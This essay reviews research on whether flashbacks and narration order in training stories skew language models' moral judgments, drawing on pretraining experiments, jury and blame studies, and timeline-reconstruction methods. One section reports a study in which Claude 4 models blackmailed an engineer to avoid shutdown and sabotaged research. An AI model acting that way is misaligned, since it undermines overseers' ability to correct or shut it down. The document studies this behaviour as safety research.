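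Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read the bad examples throughout its training did better than the one with the usual mix, with a rate of 21 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 42 percent. So a clear bias in what a model reads need not lead to the same bias in the finished assistant, and the result depends on when the model reads the biased text. The researchers could afford only one training run for each model, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

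The researchers also tried two collections of long stories in the last part of pretraining, and both did far worse than the short documents. One consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol. Telling the model that it was this character brought its rate below that of the model with the usual mix, but the researchers had also removed most other texts about AI from its training, which lowers the rate by itself.

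Tice and colleagues think fiction may be less effective because so much of it is about scenery, plot and other characters. The short documents also resembled the test more closely, and the texts differed in length. Judging by the totals in the paper, the short documents averaged about 740 tokens, the new stories about 12,000 and the rewritten novels about 169,000.

These lengths also matter for event order. For most of pretraining, the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time (about 1,500 words). In the last part, the limit was 16,384 tokens, less than a tenth of one of the rewritten novels. If a novel explains on its last page why a character behaved badly on its first, a model trained this way never processes the two passages together, so it can't put them in the right order, however well it handles tense. A longer window would reduce this problem. Tests that give a model a whole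 short story, like the one by Sakhawat and colleagues, won't detect it.

### Stories that give reasons

Stories did help in experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the earlier safety training hadn't covered such situations. The model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in one, a pattern it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

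The researchers therefore trained models on new stories in which AIs act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens was enough to reduce misbehaviour on the tests, and a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good "mental health", for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. This reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

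These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Tice and colleagues, in which fiction failed. The models and tests were different, so it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that Anthropic's stories were much shorter, at about 2,500 tokens each. Another is that their narrators explain the AI's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

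Their experiments with conversations are better evidence that explanations matter. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent. A much smaller set of conversations (3 million tokens), in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma, did just as well.

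If the moral lesson of a story depends largely on reasons, narration order could matter even when a model correctly learns what people do. Anthropic's stories put an AI's reasons close to its actions, while novelists often keep the two apart, as Proust does with the grandmother's photograph. A model might learn from a novel that people hide from their friends but miss the debt that explains why. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of conduct taught much less without explanations. They did not compare early explanations with late ones, so this is only a guess about how order might matter.

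### How far the lessons spread

An error of order can distort a model's values only if it spreads from particular stories to general judgments. Values that are taught deliberately often fail to spread that far. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character has often affected only a narrow range of situations. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

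This could count against the hypothesis. If careful training on thousands of examples changes a model's behaviour only in similar situations, a few misread flashbacks seem unlikely to change how it treats debts in general. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the bad examples had no effect on the models' results in the textbook scenarios, and even the good examples barely changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

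But poor generalization also limits the training meant to correct what a model learned earlier. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models fall back on expectations from pretraining wherever safety training leaves a gap. Anthropic's safety training was mostly about conversations, and the blackmail appeared when the model acted on its own with access to email. If a model has learned something wrong from fiction about who is usually to blame in a quarrel, the error could survive in situations that later training doesn't cover.

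Neither team seems to have varied narration order. They changed what the AIs in the texts did, whether those AIs gave reasons, and when in training the model read about them. Their tests measured how an AI behaves when it has a chance to deceive or sabotage, not how it judges a quarrel between two people over money. The experiments support the claim that texts can affect a model's behavior, but not the claim that narration order does.

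The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could write the same stories twice, once in event order and once with flashbacks, continue training two copies of a model, one on each version, and ask both the same questions about blame. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, but they also got large effects by adding 1 billion tokens at the end, half of them new documents about AI. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage would take less than 40 hours on the same chip.

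A negative result would be easier to interpret than a positive one. In the models that Tice and colleagues tested before post-training, documents had the largest effect when they came last. If reordered stories made no difference even when they came last, novels scattered throughout pretraining would be unlikely to do much harm through their narration order alone. A positive result would show that the effect is possible, but would probably exaggerate its size.

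## Does the order of telling change judgments of right and wrong?

People judge the same events differently when they hear them in a different order. In one well-known experiment, rearranging the evidence more than doubled the share of guilty verdicts. But results are mixed on whether people give more weight to what they hear first or last. No one seems to have published a test that gives a language model the same facts in two orders and compares its moral judgments. The closest tests change the point of view or a few words.

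### Which moral facts depend on event order

Whether an act is right or wrong sometimes depends on what happened before it. Each row of this table shows what the same two events amount to in each order.

| Kind of fact | Events A and B | A before B | B before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation and retaliation | Ben hits Ana; Ana hits Ben | Ana hits back | Ana starts the fight |
| Promise and breach | An owner promises not to sell a house; the owner sells it | The owner breaks a promise | The promise is empty, and perhaps a lie |
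| Warning and harm | A guard warns a skater about thin ice; the skater falls through | The skater took a known risk | The warning came too late |
| Consent and act | A woman lets a friend use her car; the friend drives it away | The friend borrows the car | The friend takes it, and she forgives him |
| Intention and outcome | A man decides to hurt a rival; he knocks him down the stairs | An attack | An accident, followed by ill will |

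In the last row, a mistake about order can remove what made the act wrong. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment about a student called Jenny, who welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether the partner got burned. Judgments of whether Jenny acted wrongly depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on the burn. Judgments of how much to blame her depended on both her mental state and the burn.

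Event order also affects how people divide blame. In a chain of two people's actions that ended in harm, participants in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* judged the second person to be more of a cause and more to blame. But in the turn-based team games in *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), the last player got less blame or credit if the result was already settled before her turn. A reader who gets the order wrong may therefore blame the wrong person, even when no one was provoked.

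Order can affect how people describe an act without affecting whether they judge it wrong. *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, by Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, found that the order of an act's good and bad effects influenced whether people called it a killing, while the agent's intention influenced whether they thought it wrong.

In the story of Tom and Mara, the order of the loan and the taking of the bicycle obviously matters, but so does the order of the promise and the lost job. Tom promised to repay Mara while he still had a wage. If he had already lost his job, he would have been promising money he had little prospect of earning. Mara's case would be weaker if she had taken the bicycle before Tom lost his job, because taking it might have made him lose it. But it makes little difference whether Tom promised to repay her just before she handed over the money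 or just after.

Other moral facts stay the same in whatever order the story is told. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a scenario in which a man whips his pony for breaking loose from its pen. The whipping is cruel wherever the narrator puts the escape, and it would be cruel even if the narrator left the escape out. A model could therefore learn that cruelty is wrong from thoroughly jumbled stories. The risk is greatest for conduct that is fair or unfair only as a response to something else, which includes conduct in most quarrels over money.

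### The same trial in two orders

Juries routinely hear about events out of order, because each witness reports everything they know before the next one begins. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, used this to test whether order can change a verdict. They had already found that jurors turn evidence into a story, and that jurors who reach different verdicts have different stories. But the jurors might have decided first and made up the story afterwards to justify the decision. To find out, they made one side's story easier to put together without changing the evidence.

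They shortened the transcript of a real murder trial to 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The prosecution argued that the defendant, Johnson, had committed first-degree murder, and the defence argued that he had acted in self-defence. Each of 130 students listened to a recording and chose between murder and not guilty. The prosecution's sentences always came first, as in a real trial, and only the order of sentences within each side varied. In "story order", the sentences followed the order of the original events, and in "witness order", they followed the order of testimony at the trial. The table shows how many students chose murder.

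| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting one side's evidence in story order moved verdicts towards that side by 15 to 32 percentage points. With only about 32 students per group, each figure could easily be off by 15 points, but all four comparisons go the same way. The students also rated evidence in story order as stronger.

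When both sides used the same arrangement, the conviction rates were close (59 and 63 percent). A side benefited from being easier to follow than its opponent, and jumbled evidence didn't in itself favour conviction or acquittal. Fiction often creates this kind of imbalance, since a novelist may follow one character through events in order and reveal another's reasons in scattered flashbacks. Across a whole library, these advantages would cancel out if they fell to characters at random, but not if writers usually gave the orderly account to the same kind of person, such as the detective rather than the murderer.

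The experiment is limited as evidence about reading because the students heard a recording and couldn't look back, which probably made the witness order harder to follow than it would be on paper. Witness order also scrambles events more than an ordinary flashback does, and the students, unlike jurors, didn't discuss the case with one another.

Hearing a story's outline in advance may matter as much as hearing the evidence in order. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reports an unpublished experiment in which 75 percent of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40 percent when it prepared them for the defence's.

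Jurors also bring their own ideas of how a crime normally goes. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington note that many jurors think "kidnapping" means taking a child from its parents and demanding a ransom. Crimes that legally count as kidnapping but don't fit this pattern lead to fewer convictions. So a learned routine can affect people's verdicts, which is the kind of step the last link of the hypothesis requires. The flaw in this routine, though, is that it is too narrow, and its steps are in the right order.

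### Reordered events and blame

Other psychologists have reordered the events within very short stories and asked people who was to blame. Studies such as Wiegmann, Okan and colleagues (2010), *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, instead vary the order in which people see separate dilemmas, so they can't show how people handle a flashback.

*Story order in attribution of moral responsibility* (Limata, Ianì and Bucciarelli, 2022) describes a study in which 144 Italian children, adolescents and adults were given six stories. In each story, one person makes an outcome possible and a second person brings it about. For example, a builder called Enzo leaves a hole in a floor uncovered, and Carlo, who knows about the hole, has a short-sighted visitor walk across the floor. The visitor is badly injured. Three of the stories were in event order, and three described the second person's action first and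 used verb tense to show the real order. Participants named the person who deserved more blame, or more praise if the outcome was good. The table shows how often they chose the second person.

| | Event order | Backward order |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 67% | 53% |
| Adolescents | 67% | 56% |
| Adults | 71% | 56% |

Limata and colleagues argue that telling a story in event order makes it easier to imagine what happened and so to see who did what. Adults who thought aloud gave an immediate verdict on 92 percent of the stories told in event order and 78 percent of those told backward, which suggests that the backward stories took more thought.

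But people may simply give extra weight to whoever comes last in the text, which is Carlo in event order and Enzo in backward order. The researchers reject this explanation because most participants chose Carlo in both orders, but that shows only that coming last isn't the only influence. If adults had a baseline preference for Carlo of 63.5 percent, and coming last added 7.5 points while coming first subtracted 7.5, the results would be the 71 and 56 percent in the table. Stories in which the person in Carlo's position acts first could separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include any.

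Eerland, Sherrill and colleagues (2017), in *The blame game*, found the opposite pattern. In their first three experiments, people put more blame on the person whose action the text mentioned first. The order of the questions didn't explain this, and the chronological order of the events didn't affect it. If the same applies to Tom and Mara, the backward telling would make Mara look worse even to a reader who knows that the loan came first. Narration order could then distort a model's judgments of blame even if the model reconstructed every timeline perfectly.

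Results for other kinds of information also conflict. In *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, the information given last had more influence. Participants chose heavier punishments when a story ended with the intention to harm, and lighter ones when it ended with a harmless outcome. In *Law and Order*, Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023) found that the information given first had more influence. Their participants read about offences, such as theft, online bullying and tripping a stranger in a café, and about the offender's background. A hard background, such as growing up in poverty, reduced the punishment only if participants read about it before the offence. This held in two studies, with 132 and 316 participants.

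Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, suggest that the conflict may depend on when people have to give their opinion. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, who was wrongly convicted in England of murdering her two baby sons. Among participants who estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence, final estimates averaged 67 percent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 percent when the defence's did. Order made no significant difference for participants who gave an estimate only after each side's full set of evidence.

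This can't resolve every disagreement, because Conder and colleagues also asked their questions at the end of each story, and order still mattered. A language model that reads a whole story and then answers a question is more like the participants who judged late. In pretraining, a model predicts each word as it comes, which is closer to giving an opinion after every piece of evidence. The comparison is loose, since predicting a word isn't the same as passing judgment.

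### How models judge a retold dispute

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the most relevant test of models. It uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. One model rewrote the posts in several ways while keeping the basic conflict the same. Four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault. They could also answer that they were unable to give a verdict.

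Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance, because the models' verdicts varied in 4 to 13 percent of cases when nothing had changed. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent of the verdicts. These retellings also removed the forum's jargon, so the change of viewpoint may not explain the whole difference.

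The removed sentences are weak evidence about omissions like Tom's missing promise, because the rewriting model had instructions to preserve the conflict. One of the additions is more relevant. When the narrator admitted to having reacted this way before, the models tended to blame the narrator more. The models do use information about earlier conduct, at least when the post makes it explicit that the conduct came earlier.

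The researchers didn't vary the order in which the posts told the events. But the models' verdicts changed more often in morally ambiguous conflicts, especially those where the models had blamed nobody. This suggests that a change of order would matter more in an ambiguous conflict like Tom and Mara's quarrel than in a clear case like the whipping of a pony.

Changing the prompt affected the verdicts even more than changing the story did. When the researchers varied where the instructions appeared and whether a model explained itself before or after its verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. This would make a test of narration order hard to interpret, because researchers who used a single prompt could easily mistake a quirk of that prompt for an effect of the order.

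Models can also react too little to changes in meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, researchers changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies by altering a few words, sometimes only one letter. One scenario describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, where higher numbers mean more moral. When the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the first version 3.70 and the second 3.81.

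The model seems to have responded to the familiar phrase about paying debts and missed how the new ending changed it. Such a model might give the same verdict on the forward and backward tellings of Tom and Mara's story, since both mention a loan, a promise and a bicycle. This would look like correct understanding, but the model would have given the same verdict if Mara really had taken the bicycle first.

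A good experiment would therefore need four versions of each story. In two of them, the loan happens before Mara takes the bicycle, and in the other two it happens afterwards. Each pair has one version that describes the loan first and one that describes the taking first. If a model tracks the order of events, its verdict will depend only on when the loan happened. If it follows narration order, its verdict will depend only on which event is described first. A model that responds to familiar phrases will give the same verdict all four times.

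### Does fiction correct itself?

One good reason to expect narration order to have only a small effect on what models learn about right and wrong is that they may fairly rarely mistake the order of events. DeepSeek missed roughly 17 percent of the reversals in the test by Sakhawat and colleagues, so it wrongly followed narration order on only about 4 percent of the before-or-after pairs. Even if writers reversed the decisive pair in half of all stories, the same miss rate would produce an error on that pair in only about 8.5 percent of stories. The error rate could be higher in pretraining, and it doesn't include the kind of effect that Eerland and colleagues found, which can occur without any mistake about order.

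Narrators and characters also comment on what people do, and a comment alone can make the order of events clear. "Retaliate", "betray", "forgive" and "take back" all imply that something happened earlier. If the narrator writes that Mara took the bicycle in place of the money Tom owed her, a model can infer from that sentence alone that the debt came first.

Readers may also be slow to settle on a judgment when a story opens with the harm. *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* reports that after learning of a bad event, people first want to know what caused it, then whether it was intentional, and then the reasons for it or whether someone could have prevented it. A flashback often supplies this information. Early impressions don't always last. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022) summarises an experiment by Engel, Timme and Glöckner in which people leaned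 strongly towards guilt at first but no longer did once they had heard all the evidence.

Authors often use late revelations to overturn a first judgment. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy's father promised him a post in the church and that Darcy gave it to someone else. Nineteen chapters later, Darcy explains in a letter that Wickham had already given up his claim in exchange for £3,000, so Darcy broke no promise by refusing him the post. Elizabeth rereads the letter repeatedly and reconsiders everything Wickham told her. A model that learns from this novel could learn that first impressions can mislead, as well as learning about Darcy.

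Besides fiction, models learn morality from essays and legal texts, which state outright that it matters who struck first and usually give the facts of a dispute before judging it. Later training adds many more examples of good conduct, often with reasons.

But a revelation corrects a judgment only if the reader connects it with the earlier act. Austen makes this easy, because Darcy's letter repeats the accusation before answering it, so a model that reads only the letter still sees both. Other novelists leave the connection to the reader. Suppose Mara takes Tom's bicycle on page 10, and on page 200 the narrator mentions that Tom had borrowed her savings that spring. If the two pages don't fit into the model's context together, the model can't use the debt to revise its judgment of Mara. The sentence "He still owed her the money when she took his bicycle" would solve this by giving both events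 and their order.

The experiments by Conder and colleagues partly support this reply. The researchers paired backgrounds and offences at random, so nothing in the text specifically connected a childhood in poverty with tripping a stranger in a café. The background still reduced the punishment when it came first, but not when it came last. Facts given late may need a clearer connection to the act than facts given early. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't compare connected and unconnected backgrounds. Readers who have spent 300 pages with a character may also work harder to connect the facts than people paid a dollar for a survey.

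Comments on conduct can also reinforce the mistake. For much of *Pride and Prejudice*, the characters who discuss Darcy's treatment of Wickham believe Wickham, and people in the neighbourhood are pleased to have disliked Darcy all along. A model that learned from the number of opinions on each side, rather than from which side the novel finally supports, could learn the wrong view.

Essays and law books correct some errors better than others. They can teach a model that starting a fight is worse than hitting back, whatever it has read in novels, but they are less likely to mention how often lenders start quarrels with their borrowers. A model could therefore know the rule about provocation and still assume, when asked about a dispute with few details, that Mara started it.

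## Does reconstructing the timeline first correct the errors?

Language models usually order events better if they write out a timeline or a plain retelling before they answer. This corrects how a model reads the story in its prompt but doesn't change what it learned from stories in training. Suppose a model has learned from fiction that lenders tend to start quarrels. If a user gives it the backward telling of Tom and Mara, a timeline can show that the loan came first. If another user says only that a lender and a borrower have fallen out, the model has no sequence of events to reconstruct, so it relies on what it learned from fiction. To change that expectation, developers would have to change the training text or train the model further. No published study seems to have reordered or annotated training stories and then measured a model's values.

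### Retelling the events before sorting them

In *Narrative-of-Thought*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024) gave small models a topic, such as an armed robbery, and a shuffled list of its events, and asked them to work out which events come before which. With the new method, a model first wrote a short story that put the events in order, then used it to sort the list. All the models saw five worked examples. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three datasets, which cover everyday activities, news topics and how-to articles.

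| Model | Asked directly | Reasoning step by step | Retelling first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 21.7 | 20.0 | 25.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5 | 28.5 | 36.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.7 | 30.0 | 42.2 |

GPT-4 scored 50.3 when asked directly, so the retelling closed about two-thirds of the gap between Llama and this much larger model. GPT-4 would have scored higher if it hadn't refused to answer questions about topics such as bombings. People scored much higher than GPT-4 on the one dataset with a human score (89.3 against 63.9).

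These models had no story to work from, so they had to order the events using what they already knew about robberies or cooking. The method therefore relies on expectations that fiction may have distorted. A model that has learned the steps of a routine in reverse will probably repeat that error when it reconstructs the timeline.

The models' answers still depended on the order of the list, even with the retelling. When the researchers shuffled the same everyday events in two ways, Llama's two answers shared only about 28 percent of their links, compared with 20 percent without the retelling. In a sample of 600 answers, the models' final ordering agreed with their own story only 72.8 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4 with some human checks. In experiments by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-4o similarly extracted the right causal chain but then answered wrongly when given the story again.

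The example stories that helped most were concise, simple and factual, like a news report for children. Zhang and colleagues suggest that figurative language and descriptions of the setting, which are both common in novels, are a distraction.

### A timeline for the whole text

*Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025) measured what the timeline step adds when a model does have a text to read, using GPT-4o on news. In the simplest version, the model labelled every pair of events in one go. In the second, it first described the timeline in prose. The third version repeated the second five times and took the most common label for each pair. The fourth replaced the vote with a program that chose the labels that best fitted the five answers without contradicting each other. The table shows the F1 scores.

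| Method | OmniTemp | NarrativeTime (sample) | TimeBank-Dense | MATRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 67.2 | 49.3 | 42.8 | 56.6 |
| All pairs at once | 62.3 | 48.4 | 37.7 | 59.0 |
| Timeline first | 68.5 | 52.2 | 39.1 | 58.4 |
| Most common of five answers | 72.4 | 55.6 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
| Five answers, no contradictions | 74.5 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |

The timeline added six points on OmniTemp, a new set of 30 news summaries in which annotators labelled every pair of the 15 to 18 main events. It added nothing on MATRES, which covers only events in the same or neighbouring sentences. That makes sense if a timeline helps mainly with events that are far apart in the text, as a flashback and the events it explains often are. But the summaries were only about 500 words long, and scores fell as the number of events rose.

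Removing contradictions helped here, but it barely changed the accuracy of models' answers in the test by Sakhawat and colleagues. This is probably because Eirew's program had five answers for each pair and could use how evenly they were split to overrule the doubtful ones, while the program in the other test had at most two. Sakhawat and colleagues think building a timeline first is more promising than correcting the answers afterwards, though they didn't test it. A timeline may help newer models less than it helped GPT-4o, since DeepSeek already reasoned at length about each story in their test and still made many mistakes on flashbacks.

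### Asking the opposite question

In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, Kim and Hwang (2025) checked a model's answers one at a time. Given a claim such as "Chad looked for his cap after he got off the ride", the model first wrote the opposite claim, with "before" instead of "after". It judged the opposite claim, then both claims together. They tried this on TRACIE, the test about events that very short stories imply but never mention.

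| Model | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, with the opposite claim | Inconsistency, asked directly | Inconsistency, with the opposite claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.4% | 68.8% | 75.2% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.9% | 86.5% | 29.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 82.5% | 38.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 85.8% | 27.0% | 17.6% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy and made its answers less consistent. Considering one opposite claim worked best, and Llama-3-8B did worse when it had to consider three, five or seven.

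The method can only expose mistakes that lead to a contradiction. A model that overlooks "had" in the backward telling will answer yes when asked whether Mara took the bicycle before Tom borrowed the money, and no when asked whether she took it afterwards, which is consistent but wrong both times. Kim and Hwang's measure does include such mistakes, because it counts a group of matching questions as inconsistent if the model gets any of them wrong. Checking every pair of events in a ten-event story would also take 45 rounds.

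### Causal graphs from real fiction

Literary fiction is a harder test than news or very short stories. *Beyond LLMs* (Li, Pan and Pi, 2025) extracted causal graphs from 50 short stories and 50 chapters of novels. The texts were published between 1800 and 1950 and averaged 5,000 words. A language model reduced each text to fewer than 40 simple sentences, and a trained classifier labelled each sentence as a situation, task, action or consequence. The language model then proposed causal links between the sentences and removed those that failed the test "If A did not occur, would B still happen?"

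GPT-4 compared the new graphs with ones that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had produced from a prompt alone. It preferred the new graphs in every case for the accuracy of their links, and its judgments closely matched those of a human panel (a kappa of 0.92). But the preferred graphs may still contain many wrong links. The researchers also didn't retell any of the stories in a different order, so the results don't show whether the method can handle flashbacks. Its first step could even make flashbacks harder to recognise, because the model had to break up complex sentences and drop unimportant details, which might include a clause with "before" or "because".

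*Chronological Passage Assembling in RAG framework for Temporal Question Answering* (2025) describes another system for long narratives, which finds the passages relevant to a question and connects them to neighbouring events before a model answers. This improved answers to questions about fiction, but the system doesn't capture causal chains between distant events, so it would probably miss the reason for an act if the narrator reveals it hundreds of pages later.

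### Rewriting the training stories

Developers could use tools like these to put stories in event order before training a model on them. Flashbacks require more than sorting sentences, because a flashback contains both a remembered event and the act of remembering it. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026) separates the two to build a test of how well models understand a person's life, rather than to produce training data. Its software moves the event to the time when it happened and leaves the remembering in place. If Tom thinks of his promise while hiding from Mara, the promise moves back to the day he made it, but the later thought stays, along with the sign that he feels guilty.

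The closest training experiment selected passages instead of rewriting them. In *Conditional Generation of Temporally-ordered Event Sequences*, Lin, Chambers and Durrett (2020) extracted sequences of events involving the same character from the plain passages that Yao and Huang had found in novels. They shuffled each sequence, deleted some of the events, and trained BART to restore the original. On five-sentence stories by other writers, the model put 79.7 percent of pairs of events in the right order, compared with 65.7 percent for an older kind of model trained on the same sequences. Training with deleted events raised the share of new events that the model put in exactly the right place from 42.4 to 58.4 percent.

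Novels can teach a model about event order if someone first removes the passages that obscure it. But Lin and colleagues trained the model on isolated events rather than stories, and didn't measure what it had learned about blame or good conduct. Nobody seems to have trained a language model on novels rewritten in event order.

Rewriting every story into event order might even backfire. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* reports that models already assign slightly higher probability to a series of sentences when it follows event order. A model trained without flashbacks would have no need to learn that "had" can mark an earlier event, and would then misread users who tell stories out of order. Training data in strict event order would also resemble the one-sided text that produced the strongest position heuristic in Joshi and colleagues' models.

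Wrong timelines are another cost. When a rewriter misreads a flashback, it also removes the tenses and phrases that would have let a better reader notice. Suppose that 24 percent of pairs are reversed and that a model misreads half of those during pretraining, so it gets 12 percent of all pairs wrong. If a rewriter misses 17 percent of the reversals, roughly DeepSeek's rate, and wrongly swaps 2 percent of the other pairs, the share of wrong pairs falls to

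0.24 × 0.17 + 0.76 × 0.02 = 0.056,

or 5.6 percent. If it wrongly swaps 11 percent of the other pairs, the share rises to 12.4 percent, slightly worse than without any rewriting. The numbers are only illustrative, but the second case isn't far-fetched. DeepSeek got 8 or 9 percent of the easier pairs wrong in the test by Sakhawat and colleagues, though not all of those errors would have reversed the events.

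### Adding labels or a second telling

A safer option would be to leave the story as it is and add notes about event order, such as "this happened before Mara took the bicycle". A wrong note would do less harm than a wrong rewrite, because the original evidence would still be there. But the model might learn to rely on the notes, which users' stories don't have.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Han and colleagues trained a small model on stories with order labels between the events, but their goal was to make it write flashbacks rather than to improve its understanding. *Salience-Aware Event Chain Modeling for Narrative Understanding* (2021) describes language models trained on chains of important events taken from text and tested on story endings and questions about event order. Nobody seems to have tested whether order labels in training stories change what a model believes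 about causes or norms.

Some of the data for such an experiment already exists. Johnson and colleagues have released about 13 million passages of pretraining text, each with automatic estimates of how many neighbouring events are related in time and how many are causally linked. These estimates could help researchers choose which stories to train on, but they don't seem to record which event came first, so they can't replace order labels. Johnson and colleagues leave training experiments to future work.

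The third option is to train a model on several tellings of the same events. If two tellings are in the same document, the model can predict the second better by working out how its events correspond to those in the first, so training would reward it for recovering event order. This would be easier with short stories than with novels, since a novel and its retelling may not fit in the model's context together.

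*NAREOR* (Gangal, Feng and colleagues, 2021) provides suitable material: 1,000 five-sentence stories that people rewrote in a new order while keeping the plot. The writers rated about 70 percent of the rewrites as at least moderately hard. The rewrites were about a fifth longer than the originals, and the share of verbs that were past participles, as in "had broken", nearly doubled. The researchers warn that one wrong edit can change the plot.

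Even a competent rewrite that reorders a story can leave out the reason for a character's behavior. In one of the original stories, a lost boy called Jimmy is scared of strangers and doesn't want to ask anyone for help. In the new version, he is terrified to be alone among strangers, but the reader no longer learns that this fear kept him from asking for help.

Gangal and colleagues used the pairs to train models to reorder stories. No one seems to have used such pairs to improve a model's judgments of cause or blame. Results from related experiments are mixed. Joshi and colleagues weakened the position heuristic with only 10 percent of sentences in the opposite order, but when Fang and colleagues added texts with unusual orders to RoBERTa's training data, the model relied on narration order as much as before.

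### What stories lose in event order

Narrators often have a reason for telling events out of order, and some of those reasons concern values. If an editor put *Pride and Prejudice* in event order, the reader would learn about Wickham's £3,000 before hearing his complaint against Darcy. The reader would judge both men correctly from the start, but would no longer share Elizabeth's mistake or have to correct it. A model trained on that version might learn more about who wronged whom and less about how a plausible accuser can mislead people. The reordered novel would also have less suspense, and might have less emotional effect. In *KnowMe-Bench*, literary experts check the reordered texts for "emotional flattening".

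Telling events in order isn't neutral about blame either. In three of the experiments by Eerland and colleagues, people put more blame on whoever the text mentioned first. If models learn to do the same, a library in strict event order would consistently shift blame towards whoever acted first, because that person would always come first in the text. That seems fair in the story of Tom and Mara, since Tom wronged her first. It would be less fair to someone who began with a harmless act and got a cruel response.

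Reordering also doesn't restore what the narrator left out, such as Tom's promise. A model like the one by Lin and colleagues could fill the gap, but with an event typical of such situations. If it added a promise that Tom never made, the rewritten story would make him look guilty of breaking it.
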